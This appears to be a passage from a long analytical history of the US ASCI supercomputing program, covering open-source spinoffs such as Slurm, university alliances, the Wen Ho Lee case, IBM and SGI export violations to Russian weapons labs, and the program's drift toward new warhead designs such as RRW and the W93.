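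Besides the license, the software needed someone to pay its developers. Lustre had paying users at civilian laboratories and companies by 2010, and Slurm had hundreds of customers when NVIDIA bought SchedMD, so neither tool depended on the weapons budget. All three tools also did general jobs that revealed nothing about how a warhead works, so the laboratories could share them freely.

However, these three examples are among the program's successes, so they cannot show how often open licensing works. Much of ASCI's software budget was for weapons simulation programs, which are too secret to release. Other open tools from the period may have attracted no users.

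Even Lustre's future is uncertain. In *From Leader to Fast Follower through the Barren Cloudy HPL Valley* (2025), Grider, a computing leader at Los Alamos, calls it "old tech" that was not built for the range of work now common. He also warns that many of the newer alternatives are proprietary and tend to lock customers in. He prefers pNFS, an open standard that still needs work. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and DataDirect Networks Collaboration delivers next generation storage solution*, Sandia has spent more than three and a half years helping DDN design extensions for Infinia, DDN's own storage product. If Infinia succeeds, DDN will control it much more fully than it controls Lustre.

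### What NVIDIA gained by buying SchedMD

The argument against this kind of spillover is that the public paid to create Slurm, but a single company now employs the people who maintain it. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the issue in an April 2026 letter to the secretaries of energy and defense (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited a September 2024 Los Alamos document on the laboratory's next large weapons computer. The laboratory expected to use Slurm as the main scheduler and to buy support directly from SchedMD.

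The existing Slurm code is still free software, contrary to Warren's statement that the purchase turned it into a proprietary NVIDIA product. The GPL still covers every version already released. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists the University of California and Livermore's operator as copyright holders alongside SchedMD, and NVIDIA would need the consent of the university and the operator to put their code under a closed license. But it could sell separate closed programs that work with Slurm.

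A subtler danger is that NVIDIA will keep Slurm open but improve it first for its own chips. Five people in AI and supercomputing told Cherney and Nellis they feared this. The AI specialists among them pointed to Bright Computing, which NVIDIA bought in 2022. They said Bright's software still ran on other companies' hardware, but more slowly unless users did extra work. NVIDIA rejected the criticism and said the software supports nearly any cluster. All five had used or developed systems with other companies' hardware, so they had relevant experience but also a reason to worry about NVIDIA's power.

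NVIDIA's record with Slurm so far is fairly good. In *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*, Jacobsen (2026) still invited outside contributions and announced better support for Slingshot, an HPE network that competes with NVIDIA's InfiniBand. But he was speaking to users of Cray computers, which HPE now makes, so he had good reason to emphasize Slingshot. A harder test, which an engineer suggested to Reuters, is whether NVIDIA would add support for AMD's new chips as quickly as for its own products. In October 2026 NVIDIA (2026) also released all of Run:ai, another scheduling product it had bought, as open-source software. This counts in its favor, although NVIDIA earns its money from chips and can afford to give software away.

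The larger change for Los Alamos is its loss of bargaining power. SchedMD had about 40 employees and depended on support and development work, so it could not easily ignore a major laboratory. Losing a support contract would barely affect NVIDIA, the world's most valuable public company. Warren was right to ask whether the departments had binding commitments that Slurm would stay open and neutral, because NVIDIA's public promise gives the laboratories little they can enforce.

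The laboratories could legally copy Slurm and develop their own version. But NVIDIA now employs most of the leading Slurm developers, as daily.dev's *Nvidia's SchedMD acquisition puts open source AI scheduling under scrutiny* reports, and a new team would need time to learn the code. The laboratories could also use Flux, a newer open-source scheduler that Livermore wrote and still develops with its own staff.

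## Secrecy in university research, security cases and foreign sales

Livermore could give Slurm away because it contained nothing about warheads, but ASCI's weapons codes, as the laboratories call their simulation programs, were secret. Scientists normally check a new method by publishing it and letting others look for mistakes. The laboratories wanted the government to trust simulation in place of nuclear tests, but very few people outside them could examine the simulations.

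ASCI's managers tried to get around this by paying universities to work on similar problems in public. As Larzelere explains, the universities could publish the general approach, and other scientists could criticize it, while the weapons work stayed secret.

### The university alliances

Weigand gave three reasons in 1996 for involving universities. The laboratories could not solve ASCI's problems alone, they needed new staff, and he wanted the universities to help build a "broad consensus" that simulation was a proper basis for confidence in the stockpile.

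More than 40 universities sent people to a meeting near Dallas that December. Larzelere writes that about 80 preliminary proposals and 40 full ones followed. Paine and McKinzie (1998) count 48 preliminary proposals and 20 full ones in *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?*, a critique from the Natural Resources Defense Council. The figure of 48 is more likely to be right, because Stanford News' *Supercomputer simulations may lead to improved jet engines under new DOE program* also gives it. Energy Secretary Federico Peña announced five winners on July 31, 1997.

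| University | Subject of the simulations | Use outside weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Aircraft gas turbine engines | More efficient and cleaner engines |
| Caltech | Materials struck by shock waves | None named in its proposal |
| Chicago | Thermonuclear explosions in stars | Astrophysics |
| Utah | Accidental fires and explosions | Aerospace, chemical and petroleum industries |
| Illinois | Solid-fuel rockets | Rocket design |

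None of the centers worked on nuclear weapons, but the department wanted them to study problems of similar complexity. Each center had to combine separate programs for different physical processes, run the combined program on thousands of processors and compare its output with experiments. Stanford, for example, planned to simulate a jet engine, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and extracts power from the hot gas. The simulation would cover the air flow through all three stages, along with heat, vibration and chemistry. In all five subjects, as in weapons simulation, some important events are very small and fast while others are large and slow, and one program has to cover both.

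The universities also got about 10 percent of the time on the department's three most powerful computers, according to AIP's *DOE Announces Supercomputer Partnerships with Universities* (1997). The department promised $250 million over ten years. Paine and McKinzie put the first five-year contracts at $20 million to $30 million per university, and NNSA renewed all five for $22 million each (NNSA 2003). The total of $210 million to $260 million means the government roughly kept its promise to the large centers. But 13 smaller university projects, which began in fiscal year 1999, lost their funding by the end of fiscal year 2002.

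Chicago's simulation code, FLASH, is the best-known product of the alliances. The center simulated Type Ia supernovae, in which a dense, burned-out star blows itself apart. It also simulated material building up on the surface of a star until it ignites in a runaway thermonuclear reaction. An image from that simulation appeared on the cover of *Physics Today* in February 2002. Larzelere calls the work a breakthrough in astrophysics, but his only evidence is the cover, which shows that physicists outside the program had noticed the work, not that it was a breakthrough.

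FLASH was a good choice for ASCI's purpose because astronomers can compare a simulated explosion with observations of real ones. If the two agree, that is evidence that a large program combining many kinds of physics can give reliable answers. But it doesn't show whether a particular weapons code is correct, since that code has different equations, data and mistakes.

The centers had to change how their universities worked. Departments of physics, chemistry and computer science seldom collaborated, and professors and students could not maintain such large programs without full-time staff. Review panels visited every autumn, and five of each panel's seven members came from outside the national laboratories. Dick Watson of Livermore, who helped run the alliances, thought that without these reviews the universities would have gone back to working one discipline at a time. All five centers created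 teaching programs in computational simulation, some of them full degrees.

### Did open research spread weapons knowledge?

Paine and McKinzie feared that the alliances would help other countries learn to design nuclear weapons. The test ban was supposed to make this harder, but the American program that replaced testing was bringing weapons specialists and university scientists closer together. Paine and McKinzie called the universities' access to the laboratories' supercomputers historically unprecedented. They also objected to the department describing its research needs to the applicants. The government had once classified even descriptions of its weapons codes, partly so that the Soviet Union could not tell which problems American scientists were working on.

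Paine and McKinzie also thought the laboratories had their own reasons to publish. Stephen Younger, who directed nuclear weapons technology at Los Alamos, wanted foreign scientists to see the laboratory's work at conferences and notice that the speakers did not present everything. He called this "scientific deterrence". A 1997 government review of classification policy added that good scientists would be more willing to make a career in weapons work if they could publish some of it. Paine and McKinzie replied that the government was putting its own weapons program ahead of the risk to everyone else.

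The department told applicants that they did not have to include nuclear issues, since such work would mostly duplicate the laboratories' own. It also said that the universities should be intellectually independent and not just provide extra labor. But it required a problem "relevant" to ASCI, which gave the weapons program a say in what the centers studied.

University leaders defended the alliances by pointing to civilian uses. William Reynolds, who directed the Stanford center, said that an improvement of a few percent in an engine could decide which airplane a customer bought. John Hennessy, Stanford's dean of engineering, expected industry to have computers this powerful before long. Stanford also said in its announcement that the Energy Department could adapt the new methods for weapons analysis.

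This defense answers the charge that universities were doing secret weapons research, but not Paine and McKinzie's main objection. A better way to simulate turbulence may be useful to a foreign weapons designer even if an engine company paid for it. A stronger reply comes from the 1997 review, which found that open research in fields close to nuclear weapons had been growing for 40 years, so other countries could have learned from it without the alliances. When Paine and McKinzie wrote, the centers were only about a year old, and they had no example of a country that had learned from them. Caltech was their best case, because it was the only center whose proposal named no use other than weapons.

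Later critics complained of too little openness instead. The disarmament campaign ICAN (2020) wrote that classified research and undisclosed contracts hide much of universities' nuclear weapons work from their own students and faculty. That criticism does not fit the five alliance centers well, since Paine and McKinzie could quote from the centers' proposals and the department's slides. It better fits some of the smaller contracts, which the department awarded quietly before it announced the centers.

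A third complaint is that weapons money changes what scientists choose to study, even if they publish everything. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, makes this argument about a computing facility that the University of Michigan plans to share with Los Alamos. She expects researchers to move toward questions that suit the laboratory's weapons work, and wants the whole university to debate the plan. The same concern applies to the 1997 alliances, where universities competed to propose subjects that resembled weapons problems. The complaint is hard to test, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have studied with other money.

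### Wen Ho Lee and the copied codes

The alliances protected secrets by giving universities different problems to solve, but this did nothing to stop people who already had access to the weapons codes from copying them.

The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos, because it suspected that China had obtained secret information about the W88, an American warhead. It never found grounds to charge him with espionage, but it found that he had copied weapons codes. Los Alamos fired him on March 8, 1999, according to CBS News' *Classified Computers Shut Down*. That December, prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information.

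On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped the other 58. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records his admission that in 1994 he used an unsecured computer to copy a file relating to national defense onto a tape. He also admitted keeping the tape outside the secure area of X Division, the laboratory's weapons design division, although he knew he had no permission to do so.

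The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Lee was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served, with no fine. In return, he had to state under oath how he had disposed of seven tapes and answer the government's questions for six hours a day over ten days. He also swore that he had never given the tapes to anyone else or intended to.

Judge James Parker apologized to Lee for the "unfair" way the government had held him in custody. He said that senior officials in the Justice and Energy departments had "embarrassed our entire nation" (ABC News, *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*). Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh defended the plea agreement as the best way to learn what had happened to the tapes (*Statement of Attorney General Janet Reno on Today's Guilty Plea*, 2000; *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*).

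The government also had less flattering reasons to settle. Pincus and Vise (2000), in *U.S. Blunders Undermined Lee Case*, reported that an FBI agent had given inaccurate testimony and that prosecutors feared the judge might make them reveal nuclear secrets in open court. The government's earlier conduct is also hard to reconcile with its claim that the tapes were extremely dangerous. A speaker in the House noted that Lee had been free for nine months between his dismissal and his arrest (Congressional Record, 2000). The speaker knew of nothing the government had done in that time to stop him from fleeing or passing on the tapes.

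Because there was no trial, no jury weighed how sensitive the files were, and official accounts differ on whether they were classified. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and Reno both said the files Lee copied were classified. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a background report for Congress, says the information was not classified at the time. Lee explained the missing tapes to government investigators, so the public could not check his explanation either.

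### What the security response cost

On April 2, 1999, Richardson stopped all classified computing at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia for two weeks. That was about 4 percent of a year's work on machines that the department had bought in a hurry to meet ASCI's deadlines. Richardson (1999), in *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson*, listed the changes:

- hardware barriers and tamper-proof seals to stop people from moving files from classified to unclassified computers;
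- a rule that two people had to approve any transfer of unclassified files from a classified computer;
- automatic searches of outgoing e-mail for secret material;
- polygraph (lie detector) tests for scientists in sensitive programs, and background checks on visitors from "sensitive" countries.

He also planned to spend $39.2 million on counterintelligence in 2000, 15 times as much as in 1996.

The first two measures addressed what Lee had done. Sandia had unplugged cables to separate classified from unclassified work on ASCI Red, but elsewhere people could evidently still move files between the two within one work area. The one act of copying that Lee admitted in court took place in 1994, before ASCI began, so the program's commercial computers did not cause it.

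Measures aimed at foreigners had much less to do with the case. From November 1999, Los Alamos hired foreign nationals only if Richardson granted a waiver, according to Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000). The rule would not have affected Lee, who was a citizen. A laboratory official said it had little effect on postdoctoral hiring, because only 3 of the 56 applicants in December were foreign nationals. But some physical science departments drew half their graduate students from abroad, so the low number may mean that foreign scientists had already stopped applying. Staff also objected to the polygraphs, and a petition from an employee group at Livermore gathered 466 signatures.

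In May 2000 Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives with nuclear secrets. They turned up behind a photocopier in June. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the incident for the government in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* and described a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity at the laboratory. They recommended ending a "zero tolerance" policy that made employees afraid to report mistakes. Their report mainly concerns the hard drives, so it is only indirect evidence about the Lee case, though it also mentions "other recent events" that had damaged confidence in the department.

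The most lasting result was a new agency. In 1999 a presidential advisory board called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and urged the government to put nuclear weapons under a more independent body. Congress created the NNSA, which took over the weapons laboratories and ASCI in March 2000.

### The same companies sell to Russian laboratories

Russia had also stopped testing nuclear weapons and wanted faster computers to help maintain them. On January 13, 1997, its atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, told reporters that his ministry had bought five American computers to simulate nuclear explosions (Diamond, 1997, *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*). Four came from SGI and one from IBM, the companies that had won the two ASCI Blue contracts in 1996.

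SGI had sold its four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories, for $650,000. The stated purpose was to model water pollution from radioactive substances. SGI had no license but said it had obeyed the law, because it had checked that the buyer was not on the government's list of banned customers. A Commerce Department spokesperson replied that the law also required exporters to know who their customers were. American companies could sell computers of this speed to Russia without a license only if the buyer was civilian and the work was unrelated to weapons of mass destruction.

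IBM's Russian subsidiary, based in Moscow, knew that its customer was a weapons laboratory. The Justice Department's account, reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), gives the sequence of events:

1. In February 1996 IBM asked for an American license to sell a computer from its RS/6000 line to Arzamas-16, Russia's equivalent of Los Alamos. It planned to ship the machine from Germany, which refused permission in May.
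2. Around the same time, the subsidiary began to negotiate with Ofort, a Russian company affiliated with the laboratory's purchasing agent.
3. In September it sold Ofort 16 RS/6000 computers and related equipment for about $1.5 million, without a license.
4. A truck took the computers from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 in early October. About a week later, the Commerce Department turned down IBM's original application.
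5. In November an IBM employee helped install the computers, and Ofort ordered another for about $600,000.
6. The 17th computer left the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 in February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's press conference.

The subsidiary told IBM's headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). Prosecutors cleared the parent company of wrongdoing. But IBM knew that Arzamas-16 was looking for computers, because it had applied for the original license and heard from Germany that it would not get one. It might have asked more questions about a large Russian order a few months later.

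The subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts on July 31, 1998. SGI pleaded guilty to two felonies in 2002 or later, in a settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office.

| | IBM's subsidiary | SGI |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Arzamas-16 | Chelyabinsk-70 |
| Value of the sales | $2.1 million | $650,000 |
| Criminal and civil penalties | $8.67 million | $1.18 million |
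| Penalties divided by sales | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Company's ASCI contracts, 1996 to 1998 | $178 million | $110.5 million |

SGI's penalties also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to three other countries. The government barred IBM's subsidiary from exporting for two years and SGI from exporting to Russia for three, but suspended both bans.

Although large for the size of the sales, the fines were small compared with the ASCI contracts, and neither company lost its work for the American laboratories. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997) reported that a federal grand jury was investigating the sales, but the Energy Department still took up its option for ASCI White in February 1998. Livermore had few good alternatives to IBM by then, which may have protected the company, though there is no direct evidence of this.

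### How one supplier could serve two weapons programs

ASCI's purchasing model made such sales possible. Reis and Weigand wanted suppliers that could survive on sales to other customers, so those suppliers sold similar products around the world. Livermore's Blue Pacific was larger than the machines IBM sold to Arzamas-16 but belonged to the same RS/6000 family. A custom computer with a single buyer would have been much easier to keep out of Russia but would have cost far more.

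The United States still had much faster computers. Export officials measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and Russia's IBM machines had an estimated 10,000 MTOPS. MTOPS are not the same as flops, but the IBM machines were probably about a hundredth as fast as ASCI Red. Even so, Russian officials said the machines were ten times as fast as anything they had used before.

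In October 1995, after lobbying by computer companies, the Clinton administration raised the speed limits for computer exports and made exporters largely responsible for judging their customers. A salesperson who wants to close a deal is poorly placed to do this, especially if the buyer uses an intermediary or lies about the computer's purpose. Congress reversed part of the change in November 1997.

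Russia refused to return the IBM computers, claiming that American negotiators had promised it supercomputers in exchange for signing the test ban treaty. The administration denied this. In 1999 the two governments agreed on a compromise, and Russia moved 16 of the machines to a civilian computing center, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. That July, three years after the sale, Clinton had proposed letting civilian buyers in Russia have computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS, which would soon allow a civilian center to buy a system as fast as the smuggled one.

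Outsiders learned about the sales only because Mikhailov chose to announce them, and the first reports were badly wrong. Diamond described one IBM system worth $7 million, more than three times the value that prosecutors later gave for all 17 computers. Court papers corrected the number of computers and their prices, but could not show what the Russian scientists had calculated before the machines were moved.

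### Public speeds and secret results

The American machines were much easier to check. The department announced the prices of its main contracts, and the laboratories could publish Linpack results because the test uses no weapons data. Anyone could use these figures to work out roughly what a teraflops cost at Livermore or Los Alamos. But the figures did not show whether a faster computer had made a weapons simulation more accurate. Even GAO, which could ask for internal documents, could not establish in 1999 how well the program was going.

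Los Alamos and Livermore held closed reviews of each other's weapons work. They also competed for money, which gave each a reason to look for the other's mistakes. But both depended on the government's belief that simulation could replace testing, so neither had much to gain from questioning the whole approach.

Younger suggested another check, arguing that Los Alamos could be reasonably sure a team was good if leading journals regularly accepted its unclassified papers. This is a sensible test of scientists, but a good team can still make an error in a secret calculation that no journal's referee will see.

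## From maintaining old warheads to supporting new designs

Outsiders could not check ASCI's weapons calculations, but they could compare the program's stated purpose with the warheads the laboratories later worked on. Officials had described that purpose in two different ways from the beginning.

### Two descriptions of the purpose

In public, officials presented stockpile stewardship as a way to maintain old warheads. A Department of Energy budget document from the mid-1990s called it a program for an era without nuclear testing and "without new weapons development and production". Robert Bell, who handled arms control on Clinton's National Security Council, said in July 1996 that the United States was not looking for technological ways to build new types of weapon without testing. Arms Control Today's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* quotes him as accepting that the treaty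 would rule out such weapons. The Department of Energy's *Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) Program Plan* for fiscal year 2000 still predicted that the test ban would "halt the growth of new nuclear systems".

Both the law and the Department of Energy's internal plans went beyond maintaining old warheads. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994, Congress told the department to preserve the country's core skills in nuclear weapons and listed weapons design first among them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*. The department's October 1997 update to its stewardship plan, the "Green Book", listed among its needs a demonstrated capability to "design and develop new nuclear weapons". The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) obtained a redacted version and quoted it in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research and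 Development under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998).

The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because a country can employ people who know how to design warheads without asking them to design any. But designers lose their skills without practice, and the obvious way to practice is to design warheads.

Paine and McKinzie report that John Hopson, who managed weapons computing at Los Alamos, told a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1996 that simulations for assessing the stockpile would probably be harder than those for designing new weapons. If he was right, the department could not have bought a computer that could do ASCI's stated job but not design work.

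### The first three-dimensional explosions

In December 1999 Livermore used Blue Pacific to simulate in three dimensions the explosion of a primary, the first stage of a modern warhead. Los Alamos followed with the secondary, or second stage, using Blue Mountain with help from Sandia's ASCI Red. The run took 42 days and ended on April 30, 2000.

Energy Secretary Richardson presented Livermore's result as a sign that the country could keep a safe and reliable deterrent without underground testing, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Nuclear Weapons Simulation Breakthrough* (2000). A Los Alamos spokesman more modestly hoped to simulate "some of the physics" accurately within a few years. Bleek's *DOE Simulates Nuclear Explosion; GAO Faults Ignition Facility* called virtual nuclear tests a distant prospect.

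By March 2002, both laboratories had simulated the explosion of a complete weapon on Livermore's ASCI White, according to NNSA (2002). Los Alamos ran its program from more than 1,000 miles away over a secure network, which ASCI's planners could not count on in 1996.

| | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Processors used | 1,920 | more than 1,024 |
| Running time | 2,931 hours | 39 days (936 hours) |
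| Compared with the 100-hour target of 1994 | 29 times as long | 9 times as long |

The target in the last row is Christensen and McMillan's estimate of how long an analyst could reasonably wait. Engineers studying an aging part need many runs with slightly different assumptions, and four months per run is far too slow. The 2002 simulations showed that the new programs could finish such a calculation, but the programs weren't yet a practical tool.

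A panel of outside physicists and computer scientists hired by the laboratories approved both results. Livermore also calculated the yields of the two stages to compare them with data from past tests. NNSA did not say how closely the calculations matched the data. It said the work would help make replacement parts and refurbish old weapons, which fitted the program's public purpose.

### Looking after old warheads

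This work was used regularly in an annual assessment of the stockpile, which Clinton introduced in 1995. Each year the laboratory directors advise the secretaries of defense and energy on whether every type of warhead is still safe and reliable, or has a problem that might require a nuclear test. By mid-2009 the secretaries had certified the stockpile for 12 years without a nuclear test.

Much of the evidence comes from physical inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service, staff examined 11 warheads of each type every year and took one of them apart, destroying it. Simulation helps them judge whether a crack or a patch of corrosion matters. The programs also helped scientists get more information out of the data recorded in old tests. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) lists a reanalysis of the underground test database among the program's achievements.

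The best-known finding concerns the pit, the plutonium core of a primary. NNSA had estimated that pits would work for at least 45 to 60 years before aging affected them, but a study in November 2006 found that most types would last more than 100 years. Richard Garwin, a physicist and retired IBM Fellow, said that the money spent on advanced computing had "paid off handsomely" in this result. It is difficult to say how much the computing contributed, because laboratories also did experiments on old plutonium, which JASON had made a priority in 1998.

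When inspectors find a part that is wearing out, the laboratories and factories can replace it in a life extension program, which aims to add 20 to 30 years to a warhead's service. Engineers can modernize the non-nuclear parts because they can test them in a laboratory, but they copy the nuclear parts as closely as possible. For the W76, a warhead on the Navy's Trident missiles, they went to considerable trouble to restore the process for making a material called Fogbank.

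### Margins and uncertainty

Because laboratory directors cannot prove that an untested change to a warhead is harmless, the laboratories compare a margin with its uncertainty. The margin is the amount by which the warhead's performance exceeds the minimum it needs to work, and the uncertainty is how far the calculated performance might be from its actual performance.

1. A part must deliver at least 100 units, and scientists calculate that it delivers 130. The margin is 30.
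2. They think the calculation could be wrong by 15 units in either direction. The margin is twice the uncertainty, so they are fairly confident.
3. The part ages, and its calculated output falls to 120. A replacement for a neighboring part is slightly different from the original, which raises the uncertainty to 20. Margin and uncertainty are now equal, and the true output could be right at the minimum.
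4. Better simulations and experiments might cut the uncertainty to 10. The ratio would be two again, with the same warhead.
5. Alternatively, engineers could redesign the warhead so that the part delivers 140 units. The margin would be 40, and the ratio would also be two.

The fourth step is stockpile stewardship as officials described it in public. The fifth depends on the same programs and computers but requires a new design. It appealed to NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, who said that Cold War designers had worked "very close to performance cliffs", meaning the points at which a warhead would fail.

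The method is only as reliable as the estimate of uncertainty, which comes partly from the simulations themselves. Scientists can allow for a poorly measured property of a material, but not for an effect that nobody has thought of. A nuclear test could reveal such an effect, at least for the weapon and conditions tested.

### The charge in "End Run"

NRDC gave the New York Times a copy of the Green Book, then published *End Run*, its attack on stewardship, in August 1997. In it, NRDC accused the department of using simulation to free weapons design from "politically burdensome, easily-observable" nuclear tests (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy, *Report Alleges US Nuclear Weapons Design Programme*, 1997). The department replied that its work would lead only to minor modifications of existing weapons.

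NRDC gave two examples the next year. One was a project to design possible replacement warheads for Trident, which the Navy had asked for in 1995. Livermore worked on a design that reused existing pits, while Los Alamos worked on one with a new pit and explicitly aimed for a primary it could certify without a nuclear test. The department expected faster computers to be a "critical part" of certifying Livermore's design.

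The other example was the B61-11, a bomb that the laboratories had modified to penetrate the ground and destroy buried targets. They did not change its nuclear parts, but NRDC argued that the bomb gave the military a new capability.

A new pit is hard to describe as a minor modification, so NRDC's argument was stronger, though the government had not decided to build either Trident warhead. The Navy made its request in the year ASCI began, so officials had replacement warheads in mind as one use from the start. They were therefore at fault for telling the public about a narrower set of uses, rather than for mission creep.

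*The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, went further, complaining that more than half of the $4.53 billion proposed for stewardship in fiscal year 2000 would go to work such as design-related research and basic weapons physics. That total proves less than it seems to, because the same physics can help a scientist judge an old warhead or design a new one.

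India had raised a similar objection during the test-ban talks. It wanted the treaty to stop countries from improving nuclear weapons by any method, including simulation, and refused to sign a text that prohibited only explosions. India was also protecting its own option to build weapons, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, but it was correct that the treaty left calculation permitted. *Test simulations and the scope of the CTBT* (Schaper, 1997) explained that whether the treaty could end the development of new weapons depended on where it drew the technical line between permitted and forbidden work.

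### Can a computer program replace a test?

The laboratories defended the computers by arguing that the country could not have had the test ban without them. According to the fiscal year 2000 program plan, the ban was possible only because stewardship offered another way to ensure that weapons were safe and would work. The argument is strong politically, since Clinton had relied on the laboratory directors' assurance when he backed the treaty. It is weaker technically, since the country might have been able to maintain its warheads through inspection and remanufacture, as some early critics proposed.

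Some people inside the weapons program had the opposite worry. Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, said the laboratory directors had asked during the treaty negotiations to be allowed tests below one kiloton, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Keeping Nuclear Testing on the Table*. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. A central question in the debate was whether the country should rely only on simulations and small experiments, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

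One technical reason for doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that it is easier to fit a program to past tests than to predict a future one. This is a good objection because a program with enough adjustable factors can reproduce every test in the archive for the wrong reasons, and the mistake will appear only when someone applies the program to a warhead unlike those tested. ASCI's better physics reduces this danger but cannot remove it.

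NRDC feared that simulation would make it possible to design new weapons, while the skeptics doubted that it was good enough to maintain old ones. The next warhead program was meant to avoid both problems by keeping new designs close to tested ones.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

Congress began the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) program with $9 million for fiscal year 2005, which NNSA had not requested. Its main sponsor was Representative David Hobson, who wanted a smaller stockpile and a smaller weapons complex. The first official description mentioned only improvements to "existing weapons and their components", and NNSA's request for the following year was still about replacement components. But in May 2005 two teams from the laboratories began competing to design a complete warhead.

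The program grew considerably within months, and Congress soon approved the expansion by passing a law that set RRW's objectives. One was to meet the existing stockpile's requirements. The designers kept to that limit with a warhead whose yield would be within 1 or 2 percent of the W76's. Because missiles now carried fewer warheads, the new one could be heavier, and the designers used the extra weight for larger margins, better protection against theft and easier manufacture.

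In March 2007 the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of defense and energy officials, chose the design by Livermore and Sandia's California branch. Both designs met the requirements, but the winning one was closer to designs that had been tested underground. Even after more than ten years of ASCI, data from those old tests decided the competition by giving NNSA more confidence that it could certify the design without a new test.

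RRW also competed with the computing program for money. In 2005 the House Appropriations Committee recommended cutting the advanced computing budget from $660.8 million to $500.8 million. The committee was losing confidence that stewardship was "performing as advertised" and wanted to spend the money on continuing warhead life extension until RRW was ready.

RRW's supporters argued that small changes would accumulate in the old warheads until nobody could vouch for them. Opponents replied that the old warheads' defects had already been removed, while new warheads would have "birth defects" that might lead to a nuclear test. The 2006 plutonium study helped the opponents because it suggested that replacement was not urgent. Barry Hannah, who chaired the RRW project group, thought that the W76 life extension met the Navy's needs.

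Congress gave NNSA no money for RRW for fiscal year 2008, but ordered a program to improve certification methods and computer models. The laboratories stopped technical work on RRW in December 2007, and the Obama administration canceled it in its budget for 2010. Some of the work survived in the program Congress had ordered, so Los Alamos and Livermore kept part of what they had learned from designing the warhead.

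### The W93 and other weapons in 2026

In 2020, the laboratories began work on another new warhead, the W93. Los Alamos is designing the nuclear explosive package for the warhead, which will be carried on submarine-launched missiles, according to *Full ahead for the W93* (Spivey, 2025). Like RRW, the W93 will use nuclear components that the United States has already tested, with newer materials and manufacturing methods. Energy Department officials told Congress in April 2024 that they would build it without nuclear testing (The Washington Times, 2024).

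Congress authorized NNSA to begin work on the W93, and feasibility studies started in May 2022, according to NNSA (2023). The studies ended in March 2025. In September 2026 the Navy announced that the warhead and its reentry body, the cone that carries it to the target, had entered engineering and manufacturing development (Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026)). Submarines will probably carry the W93 from the mid-2030s.

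It is one of several programs in the fiscal year 2027 budget request, which *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* summarizes (Liang, 2026).

| Program | Purpose | Stage in 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| W93 | New submarine-launched warhead | Engineering development | $1.1 billion |
| W80-4 | Life extension, for a new air-launched cruise missile | First unit due in fiscal 2027 | $1.0 billion |
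| W87-1 | Warhead for the Sentinel land-based missile | Design and development | $913 million |
| B61-13 | High-yield version of an existing bomb | In production | $46 million |
| "Futures program" | Apparently three new designs | Early work | $100 million |

One of the three is the Nuclear Deterrent System-Air-Delivered, a bomb for deeply buried targets. *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying it would give the president "additional nuclear options". In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee included $77.1 million in a draft bill for a bomb called the B94, without describing it. Trevithick thinks the B94 is probably the same weapon. Congress had refused to fund an earlier bomb of this kind, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, and the program ended in 2005.

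Like RRW, the W93 is a new design for a job that older warheads already do. A bomb that the government justifies by the new options it offers goes beyond that, and beyond anything the department described when it asked Congress to fund ASCI. Public accounts of these weapons programs give few details of the calculations behind them. But designers can't carry out nuclear tests, so they must be relying heavily on the software and computers that began with ASCI.

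Liang also reports that, on instructions from Congress, NNSA is setting up a team to develop prototypes quickly. The 1996 promise of no new weapons production has lapsed.

### Who decided

| Date | Decision | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1994 | Preserve weapons design skills | Congress |
| 1995 | Study replacement warheads for Trident | Navy, with the Energy Department |
| Fiscal 2005 | Start RRW | Congress |
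| March 2007 | Choose Livermore's design | Nuclear Weapons Council |
| December 2007 | Stop funding RRW | Congress |
| 2009 | Cancel RRW | Obama administration |
| Before 2022 | Let NNSA begin the W93 | Congress |
| Fiscal 2026 | Set up a rapid development program | Congress |

The laboratories moved into designing new warheads only with permission from elected officials. They wanted the work, and the New York Times called the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) a "make-work program" that they had championed, but Congress stopped it. The computing program's purpose has changed most since 2020, through decisions by elected officials.

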